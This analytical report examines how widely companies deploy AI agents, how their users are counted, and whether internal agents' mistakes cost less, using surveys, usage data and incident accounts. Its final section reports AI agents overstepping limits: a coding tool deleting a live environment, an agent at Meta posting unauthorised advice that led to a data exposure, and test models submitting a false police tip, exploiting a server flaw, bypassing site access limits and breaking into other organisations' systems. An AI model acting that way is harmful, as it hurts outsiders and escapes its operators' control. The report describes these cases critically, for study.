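The highest figure in the table is the least useful as a measure of success. Pan and colleagues write that 82% of the 111 respondents who gave a stage had systems in production or pilot. That would be 91 systems, but they kept only 86, which is 77%, and they don't explain the difference. Six people may have chosen "unknown" as the stage. Excluding them would make the share 86 of 105, which rounds to 82%, but this is a guess.

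The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty from the 195 respondents who gave no stage. The share of all 306 respondents with systems in production or pilot could range from 28%, if none of those 195 had one, to 92%, if all of them did.

Even with complete answers, the survey could not have measured a success rate. Pan and colleagues advertised it at the August summit, which people whose projects had already failed had less reason to attend. Each response also described only one system, so an engineer with one working agent and nine failed ones could correctly report a success.

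Even a random sample of current projects would overstate the share of agents that reach live use, because successful agents remain in the pool for longer than abandoned ones. For example, a company might start ten agents every month and spend three months developing each one. If two of the ten then go live and run for two years, and the company abandons the other eight, it will eventually have 30 agents in development and 48 live ones. A count at that point would show 62% of its current agents live, although only 20% of the agents it starts reach live use.

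To measure success properly, researchers would have to list every agent that a group of companies started in, say, January 2026 and check each one a year or two later. Pan and colleagues don't claim to have done anything like this, and they say readers shouldn't treat the patterns they report as "fixed prevalence estimates".

Their interviews have the same limitation, because the researchers accepted only systems that already served real users. Fourteen of the 20 cases were in full production and six were in the final stage of a pilot, but these figures don't measure how many other teams had given up.

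### Large companies have moved further ahead

Surveys of this kind are more reliable for comparing groups, if the bias is similar in each. In LangChain's survey, 67% of respondents at organisations with more than 10,000 employees had agents in production, compared with 50% at organisations with fewer than 100. Only about 120 respondents worked at the larger organisations, but the 17-point gap still exceeds its margin of error of roughly nine points.

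Small organisations don't seem to be less interested in agents. Another 36% of their respondents were developing agents for production, against 24% at the largest organisations. Including those with agents already live brings the totals to 86% and 91%, a much smaller gap than for live agents alone. In late 2025, the small organisations in this survey lagged mostly in getting the agents they had started into production.

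Smaller companies had not caught up with large ones by mid-2026, according to the McKinsey figures. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large companies scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller companies barely changed, from 21% to 22%.

Most of the increase at large companies seems to have come from those that were already trying agents. The share experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. These figures are consistent with individual companies moving from pilots to wider use, but they don't prove it, because the two surveys reached mostly different people.

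Part of the gap between large and small companies is simple arithmetic. A large company has more teams, and it takes only one successful team for the company to count. If each team has a probability *p* of having a live agent, and the teams succeed or fail independently, the probability that a company with *k* teams has at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each team has a 5% chance of having a live agent, a company with 20 teams has a 64% chance of having at least one, compared with 5% for a company with one team, even if the larger company's teams are no better at building agents. This effect can't easily explain why the gap between large and small companies widened in 2026, though, because large companies didn't suddenly add many teams.

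In a Monte Carlo survey of large organisations, 64% of respondents said their organisation had put agents into live use before the teams supporting them felt ready. The figure was 75% among the developers and engineers who have to keep the agents working. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it benefits from this concern, but the difference between the engineers and the other respondents is believable.

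### Company age and skill with AI

Fifteen of Pan and colleagues' 20 cases came from late-stage or mature organisations and five from startups, which ranged from new firms still testing their product to ones growing quickly. "Mature" here describes a company's position in its market, not how well it uses AI. The researchers estimated these stages from limited public information such as size, sector and recurring revenue, so their measure combines age with size.

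The 15 to 5 split is also weak evidence that established companies deploy more agents, because Pan and colleagues began their sampling with large technology companies they already knew.

Financial firms provide a better test, because the younger ones tend to be smaller. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 57% of fintechs were at least piloting agentic AI, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. More than 80% of the fintechs had 500 employees or fewer. If size were all that mattered, the traditional institutions should have been ahead.

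The 12-point gap is only just larger than its margin of error, and fintechs differ from banks in more than age. Still, in the Cambridge survey, poor or unavailable data held back AI at 49% of the traditional institutions but only 34% of the fintechs, which suggests how age could matter. A bank that has bought other banks over several decades may hold conflicting records for the same customer in several systems, and an agent that relies on those records will perform poorly even if the bank has a large AI budget.

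Skill with AI is harder to measure. Tinkoff and colleagues call organisations "high performers" if they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. These organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions. Nearly three quarters had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

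The high performers' results don't show that redesigning workflows gets agents into wider use, because the group's definition made it likely that heavy AI users would dominate. A company that uses very little AI can hardly attribute 5% of its profit to it. There were also only 92 high performers, and they judged AI's contribution to profit themselves.

US government agencies make up for a lack of skill in another way, by hiring contractors. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined AI projects for which agencies had recorded who developed them. Agencies had built about as many of the undeployed projects in-house as they had contracted out, but contractors had taken part in 72% of the fully deployed ones. Agencies may find it easy to build a prototype but need outside help to finish it. Brookings points out that the newer projects may instead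 come from agencies that have since hired more of their own experts.

### Agents that work but don't go live

Interviews show in more detail what keeps an agent that did well in an experiment from reaching daily use. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a scale from 0, where individuals use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves.

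Seven companies were at level 1, meaning they gave their staff AI assistants. Four were at level 2, with agents responsible for limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults. One was at level 3, with several agents that pass work to each other. So all 12 companies used AI in production, but only five had clearly gone beyond assistants. A survey of these companies could put agent use at either 100% or 42%, depending on how it defined an agent.

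Four of the 12 companies had experiments that were more advanced than anything in live use. One company in a safety-regulated industry had built a set of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. It couldn't use them for safety work because it had to document the limits of any tool it relied on, and the agents' behaviour varied too much for it to do that.

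Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found four barriers that recurred across the companies, including this variability. Another was that the information an agent needed was scattered across code, requirements and regulations, and there was often more of it than a model could use at once. Models also performed poorly on companies' own programming languages and hardware, which had barely appeared in the models' training data. Finally, confidentiality rules kept some data on the premises, so companies had to use smaller local models that were less capable than cloud models.

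These barriers make each other worse. A company can give an agent more documents to reduce its mistakes, but confidentiality may restrict which documents it can send to a cloud model. Even with all the right documents, somebody has to check the agent's work, since automated tests can show that code runs but not that it does what the customer asked for. All the level 2 companies kept a person in charge of verification, and one required two people for each code review, so reviewers become the bottleneck as agents write more.

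The level 3 company had a single cloud platform and few old systems. Its level seems to reflect its technical history more than its size, although one example isn't enough to establish that. The company still needed people to judge whether the agents' output made sense.

Leaders in larger surveys report similar obstacles. In Deloitte's survey, 72% said they lacked unified, accessible data, 70% didn't feel able to trust and govern agents, and 67% found integration too costly and complex.

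Most of the agents in the 12-company study help a company's own engineers, who are expert users and can check the results, yet several of these agents remained experiments. This complicates the argument that companies should start with employees, since it implies that such agents should be among the easiest to release. Expert users may make an agent safer, but they don't give it the information it lacks, and they have limited time to check its work.

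### How many projects organisations abandon

There are very few reliable figures on withdrawn agents. Pan and colleagues offered "retired" as an answer when they asked about an agent's stage, but only 25 of the 111 respondents who gave a stage chose one other than production or pilot, and those 25 also include prototypes and research projects. They cite a Gartner forecast, reported by Reuters in June 2025, that companies would scrap over 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027.

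Among Cleanlab's respondents with live agents, 70% of those in regulated industries rebuilt the software underneath their agents every three months or faster, compared with 41% of those in other industries. A company may therefore have had an agent "in production" all year while replacing most of its parts several times. These percentages are rough, since there were only 95 respondents in total.

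The best public record of abandoned projects is the yearly inventory of AI uses that American federal agencies must publish, though it covers AI in general rather than agents specifically. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to list each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

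The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings calculates that nearly 60% of the uses with a recorded stage were still in pilot or pre-deployment. The news site FedScoop reports that agencies had retired roughly 9%, which leaves about 30% in full deployment.

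The 9% figure understates the share of projects that agencies drop. OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory and has since stopped, so retired uses should be compared with the 2024 total. Nine per cent of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory is about 325. Brookings' growth figures imply roughly 2,130 uses in 2024, while Global Government Forum gives 1,757. Agencies therefore dropped roughly 15% to 18% of the 2024 uses within a year.

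The definition covers projects that agencies stopped during development as well as tools they withdrew from use, so this is still not a failure rate for live systems. An agency may also have retired a good tool because it bought a better one. Brookings warns that agencies report the data themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

The inventory shows the same advantage for large organisations as the company surveys do. In 2025, large agencies, which Brookings defines as those with more than 15,000 employees, listed an average of 211 uses. Small agencies, with under 1,000 employees, listed an average of five, though they may have just as many uses per employee.

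### No source combines stage with audience

Testing whether internal agents reach production more often would require data on both the stage of each agent and who uses it. The federal inventory has fields for the stage and type of AI, but OMB's list of fields includes none for whether the users are government employees or the public. A researcher could try to infer this from the descriptions, in which agencies explain the problem each system addresses and what it produces.

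The result would probably understate how common internal use is. OMB lets agencies report common commercial tools collectively, including those for writing code, drafting documents, searching for agency information and sorting internal help-desk tickets. Such a tool would not appear among the 3,611 individual entries, even if thousands of employees used it.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI, but this figure isn't specific to agents. The regulators' 2026 survey does cover agentic AI and accepted responses until 31 July (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), but they appear to have published no results by early December. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on the 2024 findings.

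The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports the stage of adoption for particular uses, and the rates are similar for internal work and customer support. Among financial firms, 79% were at least piloting AI for process automation, 75% for software engineering and 74% for customer support. But these figures cover all kinds of AI, including simple chatbots, and some of the customer-support systems may only assist staff.

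No official statistic or public inventory found for this report counts internal and external agents separately at each stage. The interviews by Pan and colleagues recorded whether each agent was internal or external and whether it was a pilot or in full production, but the published totals don't combine the two. Since 15 agents were external and only six of all the agents were pilots, at least nine external agents must have been in full production. Anywhere from none to all of the five internal agents could have been pilots.

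## How many people each agent serves

The typical agent in the Pan survey had hundreds or perhaps thousands of daily users, but a few very large systems probably served most of the people. That estimate is based on only 35 answers. Companies announce much bigger numbers, but these usually measure something other than daily users.

### What the 35 answers show

Pan and colleagues asked roughly how many target users actively used each system on an average day. Of the 35 systems, 15 (42.9%) served hundreds of users, and 9 (25.7%) served anywhere from tens of thousands to over a million. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 28% to 59% for the first group and 14% to 42% for the second, so the share of very large systems could be anywhere from one in seven to two in five.

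"Hundreds" doesn't match the survey's bands well, which include 50 to 199, 200 to 499 and 500 to 999 users. If it includes the 50 to 199 band, some of the 15 systems may have had only 50 daily users. If it doesn't, the group leaves out any system with 150 users.

The answers still narrow down the typical size. Assuming that Pan and colleagues left out anyone who answered "not sure", the eleven systems outside both groups each had either fewer users than "hundreds" or between 1,000 and 9,999. The median system served hundreds of people if at least three of the eleven were in the lower range, and thousands otherwise.

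Most users, however, probably used a much larger system than that. The 15 systems with hundreds of users had fewer than 15,000 daily users in total, and another eleven had fewer than 110,000. If just one of the nine large systems had a million daily users, as the published range implies, those nine served at least 89% of all daily users.

Few people answered the question about how many users their system had. Pan and colleagues showed it to the 111 respondents who had said what stage their system was at, but a question shortly afterwards about the respondent's own role drew 108 answers. Engineers may not know how many people use their system, or their employers may not let them disclose it.

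The paper is also unclear about which systems the 35 answers describe. Its text refers to deployed systems, but the chart's caption refers to all agents in the survey. Prototypes and retired systems may have no daily users, so including them would understate how many people deployed agents serve. But respondents who had worked on several systems could choose the one with the most users, which would overstate how many people agents serve.

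Most of the nine very large systems probably serve people outside the company, since an internal agent can't have more users than the company has staff. Pan and colleagues don't report internal and external users separately, so their published figures can't confirm this.

### Four numbers for one agent

A company can count the people who have access to an agent, the people who use it in a given month or on a given day, or the tasks it processes. These counts can differ enormously.

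Salesforce's internal Employee Agent is a good example. It answers employees' questions about HR, books meeting rooms and schedules meetings. According to Salesforce's *1 Year, 70,000 Users* (2026), more than 80% of employees had adopted it after a year, and it had handled over 300,000 conversations. Salesforce doesn't give monthly or daily users, but the number of conversations sets an upper limit on both, because everyone who uses the agent has at least one conversation:

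| Measure | Employee Agent | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 70,000 | Salesforce's headline, which calls them "users" |
| Monthly users, on average | At most about 25,000 | 300,000 conversations ÷ 12 months |
| Daily users, on average | At most about 820 | 300,000 conversations ÷ 365 days |
| Tasks processed | Over 300,000 a year | Salesforce's count of conversations |

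The 70,000 are probably everyone who could use the agent, since 80% adoption would otherwise be hard to interpret. If so, about 56,000 people have tried it and had roughly five conversations each in a year. That seems reasonable, because most people don't have an HR question every week. The limits are averages over the whole year, so the agent may well have had more users by the end.

An engineer who described this agent in the Pan survey would probably choose the band for 500 to 999 daily users, so an agent with a headline figure of 70,000 users could easily be one of the systems that serve "hundreds". Dividing by 250 working days instead of 365 days raises the upper limit to 1,200 daily users, which falls in the next band.

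The number of tasks matters most for expected losses, but what counts as a task varies. One conversation with Employee Agent might include a question about leave and a room booking. Salesforce also counts about 18,000 employment-verification cases a year, or 50 a day. As a vendor, it uses a much broader measure. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, or about 78 million a day. Salesforce compared this with 4 billion in an earlier period "on a restated basis", so it has evidently changed how it counts tasks.

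The same confusion arises with customer agents, on a larger scale. The title of Gupta and colleagues' paper on Nubank refers to "100M-User Scale", which is the size of the bank's customer base. Far fewer of those customers will have asked its agent about a missing card.

### Counting use from system records

Companies can get most of the data they need from their own systems instead of relying on surveys or headlines. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes combining a log of events with a roster of everyone who has access. The log records the user, the session, the number of turns in the conversation and whether the task succeeded. The roster is essential because people who never use the agent don't appear in the log.

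The second half of that problem is deciding who counts as a user. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant, as Young describes it, counts anyone who has taken at least one intentional action in the past 28 days, so someone who summarises one email in that time is as "active" as someone who works with Copilot all day. Microsoft also publishes a stricter classification, in which habitual users have used Copilot in at least nine of the last twelve weeks, and "power users" also average at least 15 actions a week.

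The choice of threshold matters a lot. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, which monitors how employees use software, showing that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week.

Young's own scheme has five stages:

1. **Notice:** the person has access but hasn't used the agent.
2. **Attempt:** the person has used it at least once.
3. **Navigate:** the person has used it in at least three different weeks.
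4. **Transform:** the person has used it in at least six weeks, at least 60% of the sessions had 12 or more turns, and at least 55% of the tasks succeeded.
5. **Embed:** the person also meets the conditions for Transform and has used it in at least 90% of the weeks since first trying it.

Young tested the scheme on simulated employees. In two groups of 167, at least 98% of people became recurring users, so the groups would have looked about the same on an ordinary dashboard. But 25% of one group reached the last two stages, compared with nobody in the other. The test shows that a company could calculate the stages from its records, but not that the thresholds are right. Young acknowledges that he developed them together with the simulated groups they were meant to tell apart.

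Counting the people who have access to an agent can overstate how many use it, though. *Create Your Own Work Stack*, a paper from November 2026, describes a start-up that offered all its staff an AI interface connected to the company's internal tools. The demonstrations went well, but people didn't use it regularly. The developers first suspected that colleagues found it worse than commercial products, but the paper concludes that the main obstacle was setting it up, even for a team of engineers.

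The method suits internal agents best because an employer has a list of its staff. A shop has no list of everyone who might open its chat window, and it may count a customer twice if they use a phone and then a laptop.

Counting daily users also stops working for agents that run by themselves. Young points out that people start such an agent less often both when they have successfully handed work over to it and when they have given up on it. He suggests instead recording whether the agent completed the work without review or passed it on, or whether a person accepted, overrode or abandoned it. He hasn't implemented this yet. It would help with agents like Telstra's for moving applications during a network outage, which may have no daily users in the usual sense even though many subscribers depend on them.

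### A few users can do most of the work

Even an accurate count of users can be a poor guide to how much work an agent does. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared use of OpenAI's agent Codex with use of ChatGPT, in records up to June 2026. They looked at people who had used either product in the previous 28 days, and at the tokens that the two products generated for them:

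| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

In the outside organisations, Codex generated roughly eight to ten times as many tokens per user as ChatGPT did. Tokens aren't a perfect measure of work, because an agent produces a lot of text while writing code and correcting its own mistakes. But a user count doesn't show how many agents each person runs, and more than 10% of Codex users run at least three at once at some point each week.

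OpenAI employs most of the people who wrote the paper, and it benefits if agents look important. The data are still unusually good, because they come from usage records and cover the company's own workers and outside customers in the same way. They also show that OpenAI is a poor model for other employers, because its workers have no limits on how much AI they use and many of them help build it.

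### Six named deployments

Company statements from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how large individual deployments can get. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The software company Atlassian reports the combined use of all its internal AI tools. For agents that serve customers, *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) gives a figure for Salesforce's help site, and the trade publication CXM (2025) reports one from the payments company Klarna's earnings call. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) quotes a figure for Airbnb from analysts at Raymond James.

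| Deployment | Users | Count | Date | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, Employee Agent | Employees | 70,000 | August 2026 | "Users", probably people with access |
| OpenAI, data agent | Employees | Over 3,500 | January 2026 | Users of the data platform the agent works with |
| Atlassian, all AI tools | Employees | 429 a week | May 2026 | AI actions per active user |
| Salesforce, help agent | Staff of client companies | 4 million | May 2026 | Inquiries since launch |
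| Klarna, customer service agent | Public | Over 853 | November 2025 | Full-time staff needed for the same work |
| Airbnb, customer service AI | Public | About 40% | Third quarter of 2026 | Share of support issues resolved without a person |

None of the six figures is a count of daily users, and the three external ones are not counts of people. OpenAI's 3,500 are existing platform users who might use the data agent. Atlassian's AI tools recorded over 5.3 million actions a week in total, which would imply about 12,000 active users if both of Atlassian's figures cover the same period.

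Salesforce's help agent is the external agent whose daily users are easiest to estimate. It handled four million inquiries in 15 months, or about 8,800 a day. VentureBeat's earlier *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%* gave a figure of 45,000 conversations a week, or 6,400 a day, nine months after launch. If each came from a different person, the agent had thousands of daily users, around ten times the limit for Employee Agent. Even so, it would probably be smaller than the nine largest systems in the Pan survey. Either those systems are very large, or some respondents gave their total number of users instead of daily users.

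Salesforce first opened the same agent to 200 users in a pilot, and VentureBeat's figures start at 126 conversations a week, or 18 a day. If surveyed during the pilot, the team would have reported tens of daily users at most, compared with thousands a year later.

The four million inquiries that Salesforce's help agent had "autonomously handled" by May must include some that it didn't resolve instantly. Salesforce's undated page on the agent gives a later total of more than five million conversations, of which the agent resolved just over 63% instantly. That is about 3.2 million, fewer than the four million in the earlier count.

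Klarna's figure, the work of 853 people, is much harder to interpret. It equals about 17,000 conversations a day if a support worker handles 20, or about 43,000 if they handle 50. Either total could overstate the number of users, because a customer who gets a useless answer may start another conversation. CX Dive reports complaints that Klarna's agent gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions.

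These examples show that an internal agent can be available to tens of thousands of employees and that a customer agent can handle thousands of conversations a day. They are not a reliable guide to typical scale, because companies choose which agents to publicise and which numbers to give. They are unlikely to publicise a small agent, such as one that helps forty accountants with expense claims.

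Research papers occasionally describe smaller deployments. *VIVID* (2026) describes a system at a city-level, state-owned tourism company with more than 1,500 operational staff. The system processed 2,375 orders in three months, or about 26 a day, and the order management team shrank from 15–20 people to three. Of the 1,300 employees who answered a survey about the system, 1,260 said it made their work more efficient. The user count could be three if it includes only the people who manage orders, or more than a thousand if it includes everyone whose work the system affects.

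## Whether mistakes inside a company cost less

The practitioners interviewed by Pan and colleagues said they deploy agents internally first because errors there "have lower consequences". This was their opinion, and the study contains no figures for losses. By simple arithmetic, an internal agent can cost far less than a customer agent, mainly because it does fewer tasks. But incidents reported since late 2025 include employee tools that disrupted a shop's website and tests that affected strangers.

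The lack of figures isn't surprising. Pan and colleagues found that teams usually measured productivity by comparing how long the work took with and without the agent, whereas benefits such as lower risk can be measured only after a long period of validation. A team running a pilot in the summer of 2025 would have known how many minutes its agent saved long before it knew what the agent's rare mistakes cost. The practitioners were therefore probably relying on common sense, which is a poor guide to rare and expensive mistakes even though it's decent for everyday ones.

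### A worked example

Suppose a company runs one agent for its staff and another for its customers. All the numbers are invented:

| | Internal agent | Customer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors per day | 60 | 250 |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 80% |
| Missed errors per day | 6 | 200 |
| Loss per day at $20 per missed error | $120 | $4,000 |
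| Loss per 1,000 tasks | $40 | $80 |

The customer agent loses 33 times as much per day as the employee agent, even though it makes errors at a quarter of the rate and each missed error costs the same. One reason is that customers miss eight times the share of errors that employees miss. The other is that the customer agent does about 17 times as many tasks; per task, it loses only twice as much.

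The practitioners' claim is about the cost of each error, which the example assumes is the same for both agents. The internal agent's daily loss is larger if each of its missed errors costs more than about $667 ($4,000 ÷ 6). Its loss per task is larger if each costs more than $40. If instead a typical missed error by the customer agent costs 60 cents, perhaps because most customers just ask again, its daily loss falls to $120, the same as the internal agent's.

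A rare disaster can raise the average cost of a missed internal error to $667, even if almost all such errors cost far less. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 missed errors cost $20 and the remaining one costs $650,000. The average is then about $670. With six missed errors a day, the company would suffer the large loss roughly once every 167 days. A 30-day trial would include 180 missed errors, and the chance of avoiding the large loss throughout is 0.999¹⁸⁰, or 84%. Most companies would therefore finish the trial believing that their agent cost them $120 a day.

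The formula also leaves out the cost of checking. If employees spend one minute checking each of the internal agent's 3,000 daily results, at $60 an hour, the checking costs $3,000 a day, or 25 times the loss from missed errors. They might have done some of that checking anyway. Even so, mistakes inside a company can look cheap partly because the wages of the people who catch them come out of a different budget.

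### Employee tools that disrupted Amazon's customers

An employee's tool can also affect customers. In December 2025, Amazon engineers allowed Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, to change a system that customers used. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the system was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon disputes how much the interruption mattered. It affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon also said it received no customer inquiries, according to GeekWire. That suggests a small loss, though a customer who can't open a spending chart may try again the next day instead of contacting Amazon.

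Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the problem was access control, not AI autonomy, The Decoder reported. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon may well be right about the cause, but its explanation weakens the claim that internal errors do little harm, because an employee's agent may be able to change whatever the employee can change, including systems that customers depend on. In its own statement, Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

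The incidents of March 2026 were much larger. On 2 March, Amazon shoppers saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts. According to a Business Insider report quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, the website produced about 1.6 million errors that day, and Amazon lost almost 120,000 orders. An internal review found that Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the primary contributors.

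If each lost order had cost Amazon $5.40 in profit (an invented figure), the total would have been about $650,000, the size of the rare loss in the worked example. Some of the shoppers presumably came back later, but the calculation shows how a tool that no shopper sees could produce a loss of that size.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week. One of that month's outages blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

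How much AI was to blame is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was an engineering team's "user error", which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. In Wharton's account, the root cause was an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice. Roytburg's article says an AI agent had taken that advice from an old wiki. In either account, an expert employee was between the agent and the website and didn't stop the mistake.

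### Bad advice at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 looks more like the contained mistake practitioners have in mind. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent responded without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee then followed the agent's advice and exposed large amounts of data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

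An AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive data inside the company for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest internal severity grade. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the data included information about users and that, according to Meta, it did not leak outside the company.

The unauthorised viewers here were colleagues, not criminals, which helped limit the damage. But an employee caused the exposure by following the agent's advice. In the reported accounts, the agent didn't need permission to change who could see the data, because someone with that permission made the change. A company that limits an agent to giving advice still has to consider what the people who read that advice can do with it.

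The users whose data became visible were outsiders with no part in the incident. The internal tool affected them even though their data never left the company.

### Tests that reached strangers

The clearest case of internal activity affecting people outside the company comes from Anthropic's own tests. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story.

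Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September, 72 days later (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026). They hadn't known about the tip, but then found it in the site's records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

The police's spam filter, not Anthropic, kept the direct loss small. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If a false tip had passed the filter, it could have taken up detectives' time or given a grieving family false hope, and Anthropic couldn't have warned anyone for more than two months.

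Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data for which the site required a token or a fee
- getting around limits on the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, and it informed the agencies and the White House. Outsiders can't easily check the company's assessment of its own incidents because it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

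Anthropic itself was also affected, as it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes the tests safer but presumably less realistic.

Anthropic considers an earlier group of incidents much more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

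These tests show that an agent can harm outsiders even when it has no outside users, and that the company responsible may take months to notice. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary internal agents cause such harm, because none of them resembles an office agent that books meeting rooms. The security tests ran without safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models, and the web test deliberately sent a model to random pages.

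### Air Canada's chatbot

A chatbot on Air Canada's website made the best-documented mistake involving a customer, which is also one of the smallest. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, as a web page linked in the answer explained.

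Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee then admitted, 89 days after the conversation, that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The parties still couldn't agree, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

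The chatbot's only action relevant to the dispute was giving information. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, and it almost certainly wasn't an agent in the modern sense. The case is useful as legal history and as a rare example of a mistake whose exact cost is known.

| Incident | Intended users | What the system could do | Who was harmed | Time until detection | Known cost |
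|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, November 2022 | Public | Answer questions | One traveller | 89 days until the airline admitted the error | C$812.02 |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Employees | Change a live cloud service | Possibly cloud customers | Unpublished; the interruption lasted 13 hours | Unpublished |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | None; a security test | Reach the internet by mistake | Another organisation | About seven months | Unpublished |
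| Amazon, 2 March 2026 | Employees | Details unpublished; the tool helps write code | Shoppers and Amazon | Unpublished | Nearly 120,000 lost orders |
| Meta, March 2026 | Employees | Give advice on an internal forum | Users and Meta | About two hours of exposure | Unpublished |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None; a web test | Fill in forms on live websites | Philadelphia police | 72 days | Unpublished; the tip went to spam |

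Only one of the six systems served the public, so the table can't show which kind of user is riskier. But in at least three of the five internal cases, the harm reached people or organisations outside the company, which undermines a simple version of the practitioners' claim. Companies didn't always detect internal mistakes quickly, either. Meta's exposure lasted about two hours, but Anthropic took months to find mistakes that left its own systems working normally.

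Customer agents fail more often than one lawsuit from 2022 would suggest. T-Tech checked its referral agent's conversations for critical errors and found some, but nobody has published what those errors cost.

### Who pays for the mistake

An agent's mistakes can look cheap in a company's accounts because its customers pay for most of them. Suppose 100 travellers had received the same wrong answer as Moffatt, each had overpaid by $650.88, and only one had complained successfully. The travellers would have lost $65,088 in total. The airline would have paid $812.02, or about $8 per mistake, and kept the other 99 overpayments.

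When a customer brings a claim, the company can't expect to blame the software. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also found that customers had no reason to check one against the other.

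Barry Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental development, since earlier law had already dealt with liability for automated tools that companies programmed in advance. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline claimed that its contract terms protected it but didn't supply the relevant ones.

When a company buys an agent from its maker, the buyer may bear most of the loss from a mistake. If the help-desk agent that a startup sold to a bank gives the wrong employee access to the payment system, the bank's operations suffer first. Suppose the bank loses $500,000 and the contract limits the startup's liability to a year's fees of $60,000. The bank bears the remaining $440,000. If customers also lost money, they would probably seek compensation from the bank, with which they have a contract,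 rather than from a startup they had never heard of.

People who are neither employees nor customers are in the weakest position. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic and no chance to refuse the test. Reid and colleagues describe a loss of control between different organisations' agents. Here it happened with only one agent, because the spam filter that limited the harm belonged to the police.

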